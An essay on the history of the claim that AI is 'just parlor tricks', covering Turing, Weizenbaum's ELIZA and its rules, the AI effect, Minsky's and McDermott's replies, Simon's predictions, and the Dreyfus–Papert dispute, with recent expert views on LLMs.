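# "AI Is Just Parlor Tricks": The History of a View Among AI Researchers, and the Dispute over True Intelligence

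## What "just parlor tricks" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) is "the science and engineering of making intelligent machines", according to *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007) by John McCarthy, who named the field in the 1950s. Researchers have disagreed since that decade about whether any machine is actually intelligent. Some hold that impressive programs get their results by tricks that have little to do with intelligence. Others see the same programs as steps toward machines that could do any intellectual work a person can do.

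In *Why Can't My Computer Understand Me?* (August 2013), a column for The New Yorker, the New York University psychologist Gary Marcus wrote that winners of the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest in which chat programs try to pass for people, "tend to be more like parlor tricks" than anything genuinely intelligent. He made the remark while summarizing a paper by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. The column had opened with a different complaint, that phones and search engines could handle stock requests, such as which movies were showing nearby at seven, but failed on questions nobody had asked before. When a user typed in "Can an alligator run the hundred-metre hurdles?", Google returned information about the Florida Gators' track and field team.

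The phrase "parlor tricks" covers three complaints about AI programs. One is that a program fools its judges, another is that it can't handle unfamiliar questions, and the third concerns meaning. A program can have either of the first two faults without the other.

### Three claims in one phrase

Calling AI "just parlor tricks" can be a claim about method, scope or understanding. The claim about method is that a system gets right answers through shortcuts, which are cues that predict the answer without requiring the ability the task was meant to test. The claim about scope is that the system's skill is narrow and will not extend to general intelligence. The claim about understanding is that the system does not grasp meaning, however well it performs. Skeptics are researchers who make at least one of these claims about the AI of their day, and many make only one.

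A pocket calculator shows that some of these claims can be true while others are false. The claim about method is false of a calculator, because it adds by a correct procedure, digit by digit with carries, which works as well on numbers nobody has ever added as on familiar ones. The claim about scope is true, because a calculator can do arithmetic but can't summarize a letter. Most people would add that "7" means nothing to a calculator, which would make the claim about understanding true as well.

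Each of the three claims can be true without the other two. Suppose a pupil smuggles the calculator into an exam in mental arithmetic. The claim about method is true of her, because she gets the right answers by bypassing the skill the exam was meant to test. The claims about understanding and scope are false, because she knows what seven apples are and can learn French next year. The claim about scope is the only one true of the calculator if, as some might think, understanding addition is just being able to add any numbers. By that standard the calculator understands addition, and its only failing is that it is narrow. Finally, suppose a far more advanced machine did all the intellectual work people do, by procedures no examiner would call cheating. A philosopher could still deny that it understood anything.

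Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Researchers can check the claim about method by looking inside a system, or by removing the cue it is suspected of using and seeing whether it still answers correctly. They can check the claim about narrowness by giving the system other tasks, although any claim about what a method will never do is a prediction. There is no agreed test for the claim about understanding, and some who hold it say that no test of behavior could settle it.

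The claim about scope is also hard to judge because the definition of general intelligence shifts. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means the ability to do or learn most intellectual tasks a person can. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term was once confined to technical papers and that its meaning has since shifted. A skeptic who denies that AGI is near and a company that says it is can both be right if they define the term differently.

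### What proponents hold

Proponents expect general machine intelligence from current or foreseeable methods. The idea behind this appears early on in the 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. In it, McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon conjectured that people could in principle describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects that by calling this a conjecture the four men avoided having to support it or define its terms, and then went on as if learning and intelligence were known to be computable. That is a fair complaint about the proposal, which contains no argument for this assumption.

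If, as the conjecture holds, intelligence can be described precisely, the description will consist of steps, and the smallest steps will look dull. A proponent therefore sees nothing damaging in the discovery that a program consists entirely of simple operations, unless those operations solve a different, easier problem than the one people thought they had posed.

A proponent can therefore concede a good deal. Minsky had a low opinion of the chat programs Marcus would later mock. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) recounts that in 1995 he urged Hugh Loebner, who funded the contest, to "revoke his stupid prize". A proponent can also grant that every existing system is narrow, and may have been badly wrong about dates. In *Artificial Intelligence: Past and Future*, Moshe Vardi recalls Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that machines would do any work a man can do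 within 20 years, and suggests that Simon may have been wrong only about the timing. This position is reasonable, but a forecast without a date is very hard to refute. Proponents disagree about understanding. Some think it comes with sufficiently general performance, and others think the question has no bearing on what machines will be able to do.

### Turing on why observers disagree

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, offered an explanation of the disagreement before AI research was a field. In the last section of his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, titled "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", he wrote that our judgment of whether something behaves intelligently depends as much on our own "state of mind and training" as on the properties of the thing itself (quoted in Gonçalves).

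He wrote that people have little temptation to see intelligence in behavior that they can explain and predict, or that seems to have little plan behind it. A thermostat is too predictable to seem intelligent, and a pair of dice is too aimless. People are tempted to see intelligence when behavior looks purposeful and they cannot predict it. Whether they can predict it depends on what they know, so two men may disagree about the same machine, and the one who sees no intelligence in it will be the one who "found out the rules of its behaviour".

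If Turing was right, a skeptic's loss of wonder on seeing how a program works is poor evidence for the claim about method. The same loss would occur with any system whose rules the observer had learned, including one that uses no tricks, such as a calculator. For the same reason, the initial wonder is poor evidence that the program is intelligent. Turing was describing when people attribute intelligence, which leaves open whether they are right to do so.

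Turing objected to some ways of making a machine appear intelligent. In a 1951 radio talk, he discussed speeding up a machine's learning by choosing its experiences. He warned that a builder could arrange them so that the machine simply grew into a form fixed beforehand, which he called "a gross form of cheating", nearly as bad as hiding a man inside. This is the claim about method, though many regard Turing as the leading advocate of judging machines by behavior alone.

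In Turing's best-known proposal, published in 1950 and now called the Turing test, a questioner converses in writing and tries to tell a machine from a person. Turing wanted questioners who were not experts on machines. Gonçalves links this choice to the 1948 passage, arguing that Turing expected experts to wrongly explain intelligence away. This is an inference about Turing's motives, but it fits what he had written about the man who knows the rules.

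### The ELIZA effect and the AI effect

Researchers now have names for the errors of giving a machine too much credit and giving it too little. The ELIZA effect is the habit of reading understanding into a program because its output looks human. It is named after ELIZA, a chat program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. The AI effect is the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Turing had already noticed the pull toward too much credit in 1948, when he wrote that playing chess against a machine gives "a definite feeling that one is pitting one's wits against something ...".

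Each camp's diagnosis of the other proves less than people think. If someone believed that good chess required general intelligence, and a program then played good chess by a method useless for anything else, it would be sensible to stop treating chess as a sign of general intelligence, because the program's success would show that good chess doesn't require it. Changing a criterion is an error only when the machine's success is the sole reason for the change.

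It helps to check whether the critic named the criterion in advance. According to Gonçalves, Turing was content with chess as a first testbed until two critics, the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Michael Polanyi, raised objections in 1949. His critics dismissed chess as rule-bound and said the real mark of thought was mastery of language. No machine played chess well at the time, so this was not an example of the AI effect. But it did commit later skeptics to language as the criterion, and Gonçalves asks who would have said, before machines mastered language, that using it takes no intelligence.

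The complaint that critics keep moving the criteria for intelligence is much older than current AI systems. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote in 1979 that whenever somebody got a computer to play good checkers or solve simple informal problems, there was "a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". The same year, Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* credited the computer scientist Larry Tesler with saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler later corrected the wording in his *CV*, writing that he had said "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet" around 1970.

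Hofstadter's version is about what gets called AI. Early AI researchers wrote programs for symbolic algebra, for example, and these worked so well that the subject moved out of AI and into the study of algorithms. That could happen without anyone changing their mind about intelligence. Tesler's version is about human pride and, unlike Hofstadter's, implies that people are mistaken about minds. He explained that people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal manages to do must be something else.

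A third saying, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore", is usually attributed to McCarthy, though the evidence is thin. Garson O'Toole (2024), in *Quote: As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore*, found it in well-known books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman, who all cite Vardi's 2012 article, which gives no source. The earliest attribution O'Toole could find is an obituary from October 2011, the month McCarthy died. In it, *John McCarthy*, the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer says he heard McCarthy make the remark, but gives no date. O'Toole also found similar anonymous sayings from the early 1980s, including "If it works, it isn't AI" in 1984 and "If you can understand how it works, it isn't AI" in 1982, which is close to Turing's point about the man who knows the rules. McCarthy probably did say it, and he may well have been repeating a joke already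 well known in the field.

McCarthy, to whom the complaint about moving criteria is attributed, did not apply it to every dismissal of AI. He made the claim about method himself against one of AI's most famous successes, the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the world chess champion. Vardi reports that McCarthy was disappointed because Deep Blue had won through sheer computing power, whereas expert players rely on a deep understanding of the game.

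### The systems in dispute

How easily an observer can find out the rules depends on the kind of system, and "AI" is a loose term for several kinds. Bender argues that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play Go, transcribe speech, recommend products and write text. She thinks grouping them together is part of the sales pitch, because it suggests that one piece of technology does all of this. Her point also applies to the skeptics' slogan, since evidence that one of these programs relies on a trick is not evidence about the others.

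Symbolic AI consists of explicit facts and rules in a formal language. If a programmer writes that all birds have wings and that a robin is a bird, the program can derive that a robin has wings. For harder problems, it searches through many possible chains of steps, usually guided by heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often work but aren't guaranteed to. A patient reader can see from the program why it gave its answer. The approach dominated the field's early decades and still has advocates. In 2026, Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presented a purely symbolic program that solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. It cost $0.000035 a puzzle, and a person can read every step. Case and Danger do not want the field to return to symbols alone, and they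 got a better result by combining their program with a neural one.

Statistical learning replaces the handwritten rules with a model that has adjustable numbers, called parameters, and fits those numbers to data. A simple spam filter learns from labeled mail how much each word should count toward classifying a message as spam. A neural network is a statistical model made of many simple connected units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by the strengths of its connections, adds the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. During training, an algorithm repeatedly compares the network's output with the desired output and slightly adjusts every connection strength to reduce the error. The aim is generalization, meaning success on cases outside the training data. The designers know the training procedure completely, but they cannot tell just by inspecting the finished network what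 rules it follows.

A large language model (LLM) is a very large neural network that developers first train to predict text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. It writes by choosing one, adding it to the passage and repeating the process. Developers then usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs. "It only predicts the next word" is probably the most common form of the parlor-trick charge today. It accurately describes the form of the output but leaves out what the network has to compute to predict well, which is what skeptics and proponents disagree about.

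### Five researchers and no agreed definition

Nobody has a definition of intelligence that would settle the matter. In 1923 the psychologist Edwin Boring wrote that "Intelligence is what the tests test". Brock (2026) quotes him in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* and adds that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some 70 expert definitions, no two quite alike.

In September 2026 the journalist Sara Talpos interviewed five experts about AI's intelligence for the magazine Undark. Antipov (2026) reported in *А ИИ вообще разумен?* ("Is AI Intelligent at All?") that they could not agree on what would count as intelligence. Bender, the most skeptical, said that LLMs find patterns in enormous amounts of text and that skill with words does not prove a grasp of their meaning. She said readers assume a mind behind any coherent passage and supply the meaning themselves. This is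 the claim about understanding, and it uses the ELIZA effect to explain why so many people think machines understand. Downes (2026), who reviewed the interviews in *What Does the ‘I’ in AI Really Mean?*, was unconvinced. He asked how humans attach meaning to words, suspected that the experts did not know, and concluded that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally the same. His question does not show that machines understand, but it does show that the argument that they cannot lacks an account of how humans do.

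A month earlier, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had argued in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) that AI does not "think" or "reason" as humans do. She gave Talpos the example of a broken dishwasher. ChatGPT's repair instructions include pressing the red button to the left of the door, but the machine has two red buttons. A person would probably work out which one was meant by looking the machine over, but Mitchell doubts that an LLM could apply its own advice in an unfamiliar kitchen. Her claim is about the scope of an LLM's abilities, and it could be tested with a real dishwasher.

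The computer scientist Anima Anandkumar defined intelligence as the ability to learn from data and adapt to circumstances. Current systems do both, so she is willing to call them intelligent, and she thinks similarity to humans is too narrow a standard. Her example was a weather model she helped build, which Antipov says runs tens of thousands of times faster than conventional methods. Bender could accept every figure about that model and still deny that it thinks. Much of her disagreement with Anandkumar is about the word "intelligence", but they also disagree about what to expect of LLMs.

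The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted that intelligence is a single ability. In her view, people have different skills for different problems, and some of these skills conflict. The drive to reach a particular goal quickly, for example, conflicts with the urge to explore for no obvious benefit, as small children do when they spend hours dropping things and opening boxes. If she is right, it is a mistake for proponents to treat general intelligence as one quantity that grows past the human level, or for skeptics to point to a single missing ingredient that would turn a trick into real intelligence.

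## Explaining how a program works: ELIZA and its successors

Turing predicted in 1948 that people who learn a machine's rules will stop seeing intelligence in it. In the 1960s the programmer Joseph Weizenbaum set out to make this happen by publishing the rules of programs that had impressed people. His argument against the programs rests on these rules, which anyone can inspect.

### A game of five in a row

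*How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent* (Weizenbaum, 1962) describes a program that plays five-in-a-row, a game like tic-tac-toe but on a larger board, traditionally 19 by 19. Two players take turns marking squares, and the first to get five adjacent marks in a straight line wins. The program usually beat novices, even when it moved second, and Weizenbaum never managed to beat it.

For each player, the program looks at every run of five adjacent squares that contains none of the opponent's marks. A run with one of the player's own marks scores 5 points, a run with two scores 25, a run with three 80 and a run with four 1,000. An empty square's value to a player is the total score of all the runs that pass through it. For example, a square on three runs with one mark each and one run with two marks is worth 3 × 5 + 25 = 40. The program multiplies the machine's values by the ratio of the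 machine's highest square value to the opponent's. It then adds each square's two values and plays where the sum is highest. Including the opponent's values lets the program block squares that would help the opponent. The multiplication makes it attack when it is ahead and defend when it is behind, which gave its play what Weizenbaum called "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity".

He opened the article with an observation he credited to Minsky, that people tend to see intelligence in an activity when they can't understand how it gets its results. Once they begin to understand, they often feel "fooled a little" and call the same behavior "merely mechanical". Weizenbaum concluded, with some sarcasm, that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program sets out to fool people. He proposed measuring the programmer's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time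 they take to catch on. By his reasoning, the programs with the highest IQs would be those so complicated that their programmers had lost track of them.

The article also reports that, in printouts of the games, novices often chose exactly the move the program would have made in their place. This makes "merely mechanical" an awkward criticism of the program, because if its play was mechanical, theirs may have been too. Choosing the same moves doesn't prove that they used the same procedure, however. After many games, a novice would suddenly begin to play quite differently and from then on would beat the program fairly regularly. The program could not make that change, which is good evidence for the claim about scope whether or not anyone ever felt fooled.

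### How ELIZA produces a reply

Weizenbaum then moved to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he wrote ELIZA, a program that holds typed conversations. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains how the program works. It takes its rules for each kind of conversation from a separate list, called a script. His best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who encourages patients to keep talking. He chose a therapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking.

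ELIZA first searches for keywords by reading the sentence from left to right and looking up each word in a dictionary (the largest at the time held about 50 keywords). As it reads, it replaces certain words, such as "my" with "your" and "me" with "you". Keywords can have ranks, and the highest-ranking one determines the reply. "I know everybody laughed at me" contains the keywords "I" and "everybody". Weizenbaum ranked "everybody" higher because people who say it are very often thinking of someone specific, so the program can reply "Who in particular are you thinking of". The program also cuts the input at commas and periods, so it works on only a single phrase or sentence.

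Next it takes the sentence apart with one of the keyword's templates. One of Weizenbaum's examples is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. It divides "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". If a template doesn't fit, the program tries the next one. A reassembly rule then builds the reply. The rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) inserts the third part and produces "What makes you think I hate you". A template usually has several reassembly rules, and the program uses them in turn to avoid repeating itself. Weizenbaum compared the procedure to that of a foreigner who catches only a couple of words but wants to seem interested.

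The script that Weizenbaum printed with the paper makes it possible to work out replies by hand. In his sample conversation the user types "My mother takes care of me." The word "my" is a keyword, and after the swaps the sentence reads "your mother takes care of you". The first template for "my" is (0 YOUR 0 (/FAMILY) 0), where /FAMILY matches any word that the script labels as a family word. It divides the sentence into five parts, of which the first and third are empty. The second is "your", the fourth is "mother", and the fifth is "takes care of you". The script lists four replies for this template:

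1. "Tell me more about your family"
2. "Who else in your family", followed by the fifth part
3. "Your", followed by the fourth part
4. "What else comes to mind when you think of your", followed by the fourth part

The user had just mentioned her mother, which used up the first reply, so ELIZA prints the second, "Who else in your family takes care of you". When she then types "My father", ELIZA prints the third, "Your father", and a later sentence about her father produces the fourth. ELIZA is going down the list in order, though it seems to be following her story. If she had typed "My mother died last week" when the second reply was due, ELIZA would have printed "Who else in your family died last week".

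If the input contains no keyword, ELIZA can print a stock remark such as "Please go on" or return to something the user said earlier. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program stores a reworded copy of that sentence. Early in the sample conversation, the user says that her boyfriend made her come. At the end she types only "Bullies.", which is not a keyword, and ELIZA prints the stored sentence as a question about whether that has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The program would have printed the same question in reply to any input without a keyword at that point, even though it looks like a therapist's insight.

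### Does explaining ELIZA explain it away?

Weizenbaum began the paper by arguing that once someone explains a program's inner workings in plain language, "its magic crumbles away" and the observer sees "a mere collection of procedures, each quite comprehensible". The observer then thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the shelf for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to do this with ELIZA.

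This describes people's reactions well, and Turing described them similarly. But it is a weak argument that ELIZA is unintelligent, because every program is a collection of procedures.

Near the end of the paper, Weizenbaum made a much better argument. He wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what he is told, not just whether he can keep a conversation going. Suppose a man says that he isn't married and later speaks of his wife. A listener might infer that he is widowed or divorced. ELIZA can't make that inference, because it throws away nearly everything the user types. A longer script would not help, since the limit is in the program. The argument supports the claim about method, because it shows that ELIZA keeps a conversation going without following it, and it also supports the claim about scope. Both conclusions come from particular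 rules, and anyone with a copy of the program can check them.

Weizenbaum left open the possibility that a machine could understand. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he argued that how much understanding is adequate depends on the purpose of the conversation, and that absolute understanding is impossible for people as well as machines. He had already suggested improvements to ELIZA, such as a store of facts about the world and a gradually built model of the user's beliefs.

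### How users reacted

According to the 1966 paper, some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. The best-known user is Weizenbaum's secretary. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) traces her story through his writings. In 1967 he wrote that she had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew she was talking to a machine. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" In a 1976 book he wrote that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes his later explanation that people had become desperate enough for connection to put aside their judgment.

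The story is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a machine, but Weizenbaum doesn't say whether she knew its rules. Her wish for privacy also doesn't imply that she thought ELIZA understood her, since people hide their diaries without believing that a diary understands them.

Weizenbaum called the sample conversation typical, but the Eliza Archaeology project found several versions of it in print and in the MIT archives, along with signs that someone had edited the text by hand. In a version from March 1965, the user hopes to get along with her father, and her mother does not appear. The project thinks Weizenbaum probably combined several conversations. The published dialogue therefore shows what the rules can produce, but not how often ELIZA did so well.

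Historians have also questioned what Weizenbaum meant ELIZA to be. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that he built it as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret computers, with DOCTOR as an example script. The full title of Weizenbaum's paper describes ELIZA as a program "for the study of natural language communication between man and machine". He proposed experiments in which users would believe that a person was typing the replies, while the experimenter gradually made the program worse to find out when they stopped believing it. His archives contain an unpublished outline for more work of this kind.

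He never carried it out, although researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA to study conversation. Copies of the program spread without its research purpose. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at a nearby consulting company, wrote a version that spread over the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a magazine printed another version that owners of home computers could type in. Shrager presents his account as a hypothesis, but it fits the 1966 paper well. If it is right, Weizenbaum's main subject was the user. Gonçalves makes the related point that Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn to converse, whereas Weizenbaum skipped the learning and scripted the prompts.

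### McDermott's renaming test

A program can mislead its author as well as its users. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, made fun of bad habits among AI researchers, and Ireson-Paine notes that he admitted to having them himself. One was giving parts of a program flattering names. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes his example of a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. McDermott wrote that such a researcher is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question" and may mislead many people, "most prominently himself". He said the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and see whether he can still convince anyone that it does part of the work of understanding.

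McDermott applied the same test to stored facts. A program might contain an entry called HAPPINESS linked to one called STATE-OF-MIND, and the programmer might suppose that the program now knows something about happiness. *Truly Part of You* (Read the Sequences) explains that if the programmer renames STATE-OF-MIND as G1073, the program records that happiness is a G1073, which in McDermott's words "looks much more dubious".

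ELIZA has names like these too. Its list of stored sentences is called MEMORY, and its label on "mother" is FAMILY. Replacing both names with meaningless codes throughout the program would not change its replies. But it would make it much more obvious that MEMORY is a queue of reworded sentences to use when there is a gap in the conversation, and that FAMILY is only used to match templates.

Renaming a program is a better test than seeing whether an explanation ends the observer's admiration. A new name can't change what a program does, so any admiration that disappears with the old name wasn't based on the program's abilities. An explanation both removes the mystery and supplies new facts, which makes it hard to tell whether the observer has lost interest or learned of a real defect. Still, renaming only removes a bad reason for believing that a program understands. A calculator's addition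 routine would still add correctly if it were named G0034, and anyone could confirm this by giving it sums.

### Minsky's reply

Minsky had noticed the feeling of being fooled before Weizenbaum wrote about it, but he did not think it counted against machines. *Why People Think Computers Can't* (Minsky, 1982) disputed the common belief that a computer that seems to think is producing "merely a superficial imitation of human intelligence". Minsky thought computer specialists were prone to this belief because they are so used to explaining that a computer contains only small electric currents, and they conclude that it has no room for a mind. He also rejected a similar inference, that computers can do only logic because logic explains their circuits, and compared it to trying to work out the purpose of houses from how bricks work.

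His best example was a program by Daniel Bobrow from the mid-1960s that solved algebra problems written in English. In one such problem, Bill's father's uncle is twice as old as Bill's father. In two years Bill's father will be three times as old as Bill, and the three ages add up to 92. If *b*, *f* and *u* are the ages of Bill, his father and the uncle, the equations are:

*u* = 2*f*

*f* + 2 = 3(*b* + 2)

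*u* + *f* + *b* = 92

The solution is that Bill is 8, his father 28 and the uncle 56. Students find the equations easier to solve than to set up. Bobrow's program set them up using what Minsky openly called tricks, such as a guess that "is" usually means "equals". It had no representation of what an uncle is, or of any connection between "old" and time. With a couple of hundred facts about words, like the one about "is", it sometimes got the right answer.

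Minsky asked whether "several hundred thousand" tricks might capture meaning even if several hundred could not. Bobrow's program is a reason to take the question seriously, because it passes a small version of Weizenbaum's own test. It draws the valid conclusion that Bill is 8, which is not stated anywhere in the problem. ELIZA could never do that. Yet both programs can be fully explained, and an observer could say "I could have written that" of either, so being explicable can't be what makes ELIZA worse at understanding.

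Minsky also had a theory of what the larger collection of tricks would look like. A person can recognize three things by counting them, matching them against a standard set, or seeing a pair and one more. He denied that any one of these is the real meaning of "three". Someone who gets stuck with one method can switch to another, and he thought that understanding consists of having such a network of methods. In this view, neither a program nor a child with only a single rigid definition would really understand numbers.

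Skeptics who look inside a program find no part that does the understanding. Minsky answered that they wouldn't find one inside a person either. If an inner self did our understanding, it would need another self inside it to do its own, and so on without end. He developed the idea in his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, which describes the mind as many small processes, none of them intelligent on its own.

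Minsky's reply defeats the argument that a program can't be intelligent because we can explain it. If people think by means of simple physical processes, the same argument would show that people don't think. A skeptic must either deny that human thought works this way or point to something that programs lack, rather than to the fact that we can explain them. Minsky predicted that enough tricks would add up to understanding, but he did not show it, and in 1982 he admitted that researchers did not know nearly enough to build programs with good common sense.

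Not just any tricks will do, since a program with several hundred thousand more rules than ELIZA would still discard its input if the rules were of the same kind. Minsky recognized that the parts have to work together, and he described a program by Terry Winograd that followed typed instructions about toy blocks. While one part analyzed the grammar of "Pick up the block", another could check whether a block is the kind of thing one can pick up. The program needed about a thousand pieces of knowledge for its toy world, ten times as many as an earlier program had needed for college calculus.

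## Critics and review panels, 1965 to 1973

Weizenbaum argued against individual programs by publishing their rules. Between 1965 and 1973, other critics examined whole fields of AI research and asked whether the results matched what researchers had promised. Nobody denied that some programs worked, and the argument was mostly about how far one could extrapolate from them.

### What Simon and Newell predicted

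The best-known promises come from a talk that Herbert Simon gave to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on November 14, 1957. The printed version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), credits the content to Allen Newell as well. Simon said the world already had "machines that think, that learn and that create", and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as people do. He then made four predictions for the next ten years:

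1. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997, 30 years late.
2. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, and AI systems have since proved theorems whose importance nobody disputes.
3. A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. It is hard to say when this came true, because it depends on which critics count.
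4. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. This has not happened.

None of the four predictions came true by the deadline. The fourth followed from Simon's view that a program simulating human thought is a psychological theory, with the same standing as the equations of physics. Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech. The mathematician Richard Bellman was one critic, and his reply reached the journal in March 1958, according to Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism* (2019). In a 1998 e-mail, Simon wrote that the predictions had nothing to do with the Turing test. They were about what machines would accomplish, so they bear on the claim about scope, not the one about understanding.

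Simon's defenders can say he was wrong only about the timing, as Vardi suggested of his 1965 forecast. But in 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw also wrote that computers could reach these goals by "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. That was a much riskier claim, and the one their most persistent critic attacked.

### Dreyfus: climbing a tree to reach the moon

The RAND Corporation, a research organization in California, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate its AI research. The connection came through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) reviewed game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, and reported a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties".

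Dreyfus's main example was chess. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos beat a weak player on a six-by-six board. Nine years later, he wrote, the only improvement seemed to be that machines now played badly on a full-sized board. The program by Newell, Shaw and Simon had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Progress was also slow in theorem proving. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved school geometry theorems, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1963 they were not.

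The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress toward the moon. The climber gets higher with every branch, so he can't tell from his height that he has chosen the wrong method. Researchers who counted each new program as a step toward human intelligence were assuming that intelligence is a continuum. But the comparison can't show that AI is like climbing a tree rather than like building an early airplane. To show that, Dreyfus needed to say what the programs lacked, and he named three abilities.

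Dreyfus called the first "fringe consciousness". In a transcript Simon had published, a chess player thinking aloud notices that a rook is undefended, then works out move by move how to exploit it. Programs do the second part, which Dreyfus called "counting out". But the player had not found the rook by checking every piece. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions per move, and the player would need many of those for counting out. Dreyfus concluded that a vague awareness of the whole board draws a player's attention to the promising area without any search.

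The second was the ability to tell what is essential in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its solutions to logic problems. It ignored small changes, such as swapping the order of two symbols, solved the simplified problem and used that solution as a guide to the full one. This required sorting the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones, and Dreyfus pointed out that the researchers had done this themselves before the programming began. Anyone can check this version of the claim about method, and I can find no good answer to it for that program, because the researchers had done the part that took insight.

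The third was tolerance of ambiguity. "Stand near me" means one distance when said to a child in a crowd and another when said to a fellow scientist at a bomb test, and people settle on a meaning just precise enough for the situation. Dreyfus borrowed his best example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a disillusioned translation researcher. It was the sentence "The box was in the pen," in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know that "pen" means a playpen because they know how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work this out, and that giving it an encyclopedia of such facts was a fantasy.

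Dreyfus concluded that digital computers could manage rote association and simple formal problems such as tic-tac-toe and checkers, but would make little progress in chess and none in everyday activities such as using language. Those activities, he thought, required a different kind of computer, whose only existing prototype was the brain. He compared AI researchers to alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to turn lead into gold.

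### Papert's reply and a game of chess

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at MIT, answered Dreyfus in an angry draft that he never finished, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert complained that Dreyfus took the failure of one procedure as proof that no procedure could work. For example, Dreyfus argued that a computer would take too long to search an enormous list of facts, as if it had to read a telephone directory from the first page to find a number. Alphabetical order solves that problem, and programmers had better methods.

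Papert also attacked the distinction Dreyfus drew between checkers and chess. Dreyfus had written that in checkers "one can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves". Even with only five legal moves per turn, 20 turns produce 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences. A computer that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a move. So checkers programs played well without examining every sequence, and checkers differed from chess only in degree. Papert wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation had room for "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". This was Papert's most important objection, because Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from programs that ran on very small ones.

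Papert replied to the argument about fringe consciousness that introspection is a poor guide to mechanisms. A clear blue sky looks continuous, though the retina is a mosaic of separate cells. He also described a robot at MIT that recognized building blocks. Someone who watched it sort them without seeing its program might never be able to state its rule, and might conclude that no program could do it. So a computer might be able to recognize a face even though people can't state the rules for doing so.

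Papert was less convincing about stagnation. He said that a maturing science moves from building whole machines to solving technical problems, and that outsiders mistake this change for stagnation. That can happen, but researchers in a field that really was stagnant could make the same argument.

In 1967 he arranged for Dreyfus to play MacHack VI, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game with his words from 1965, that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about existing programs, not making a prediction. Many accounts go further. The chess.com article *MacHack Attack*, for example, says he asserted that no program could beat a ten-year-old, but he had written only that one program had lost to a ten-year-old.

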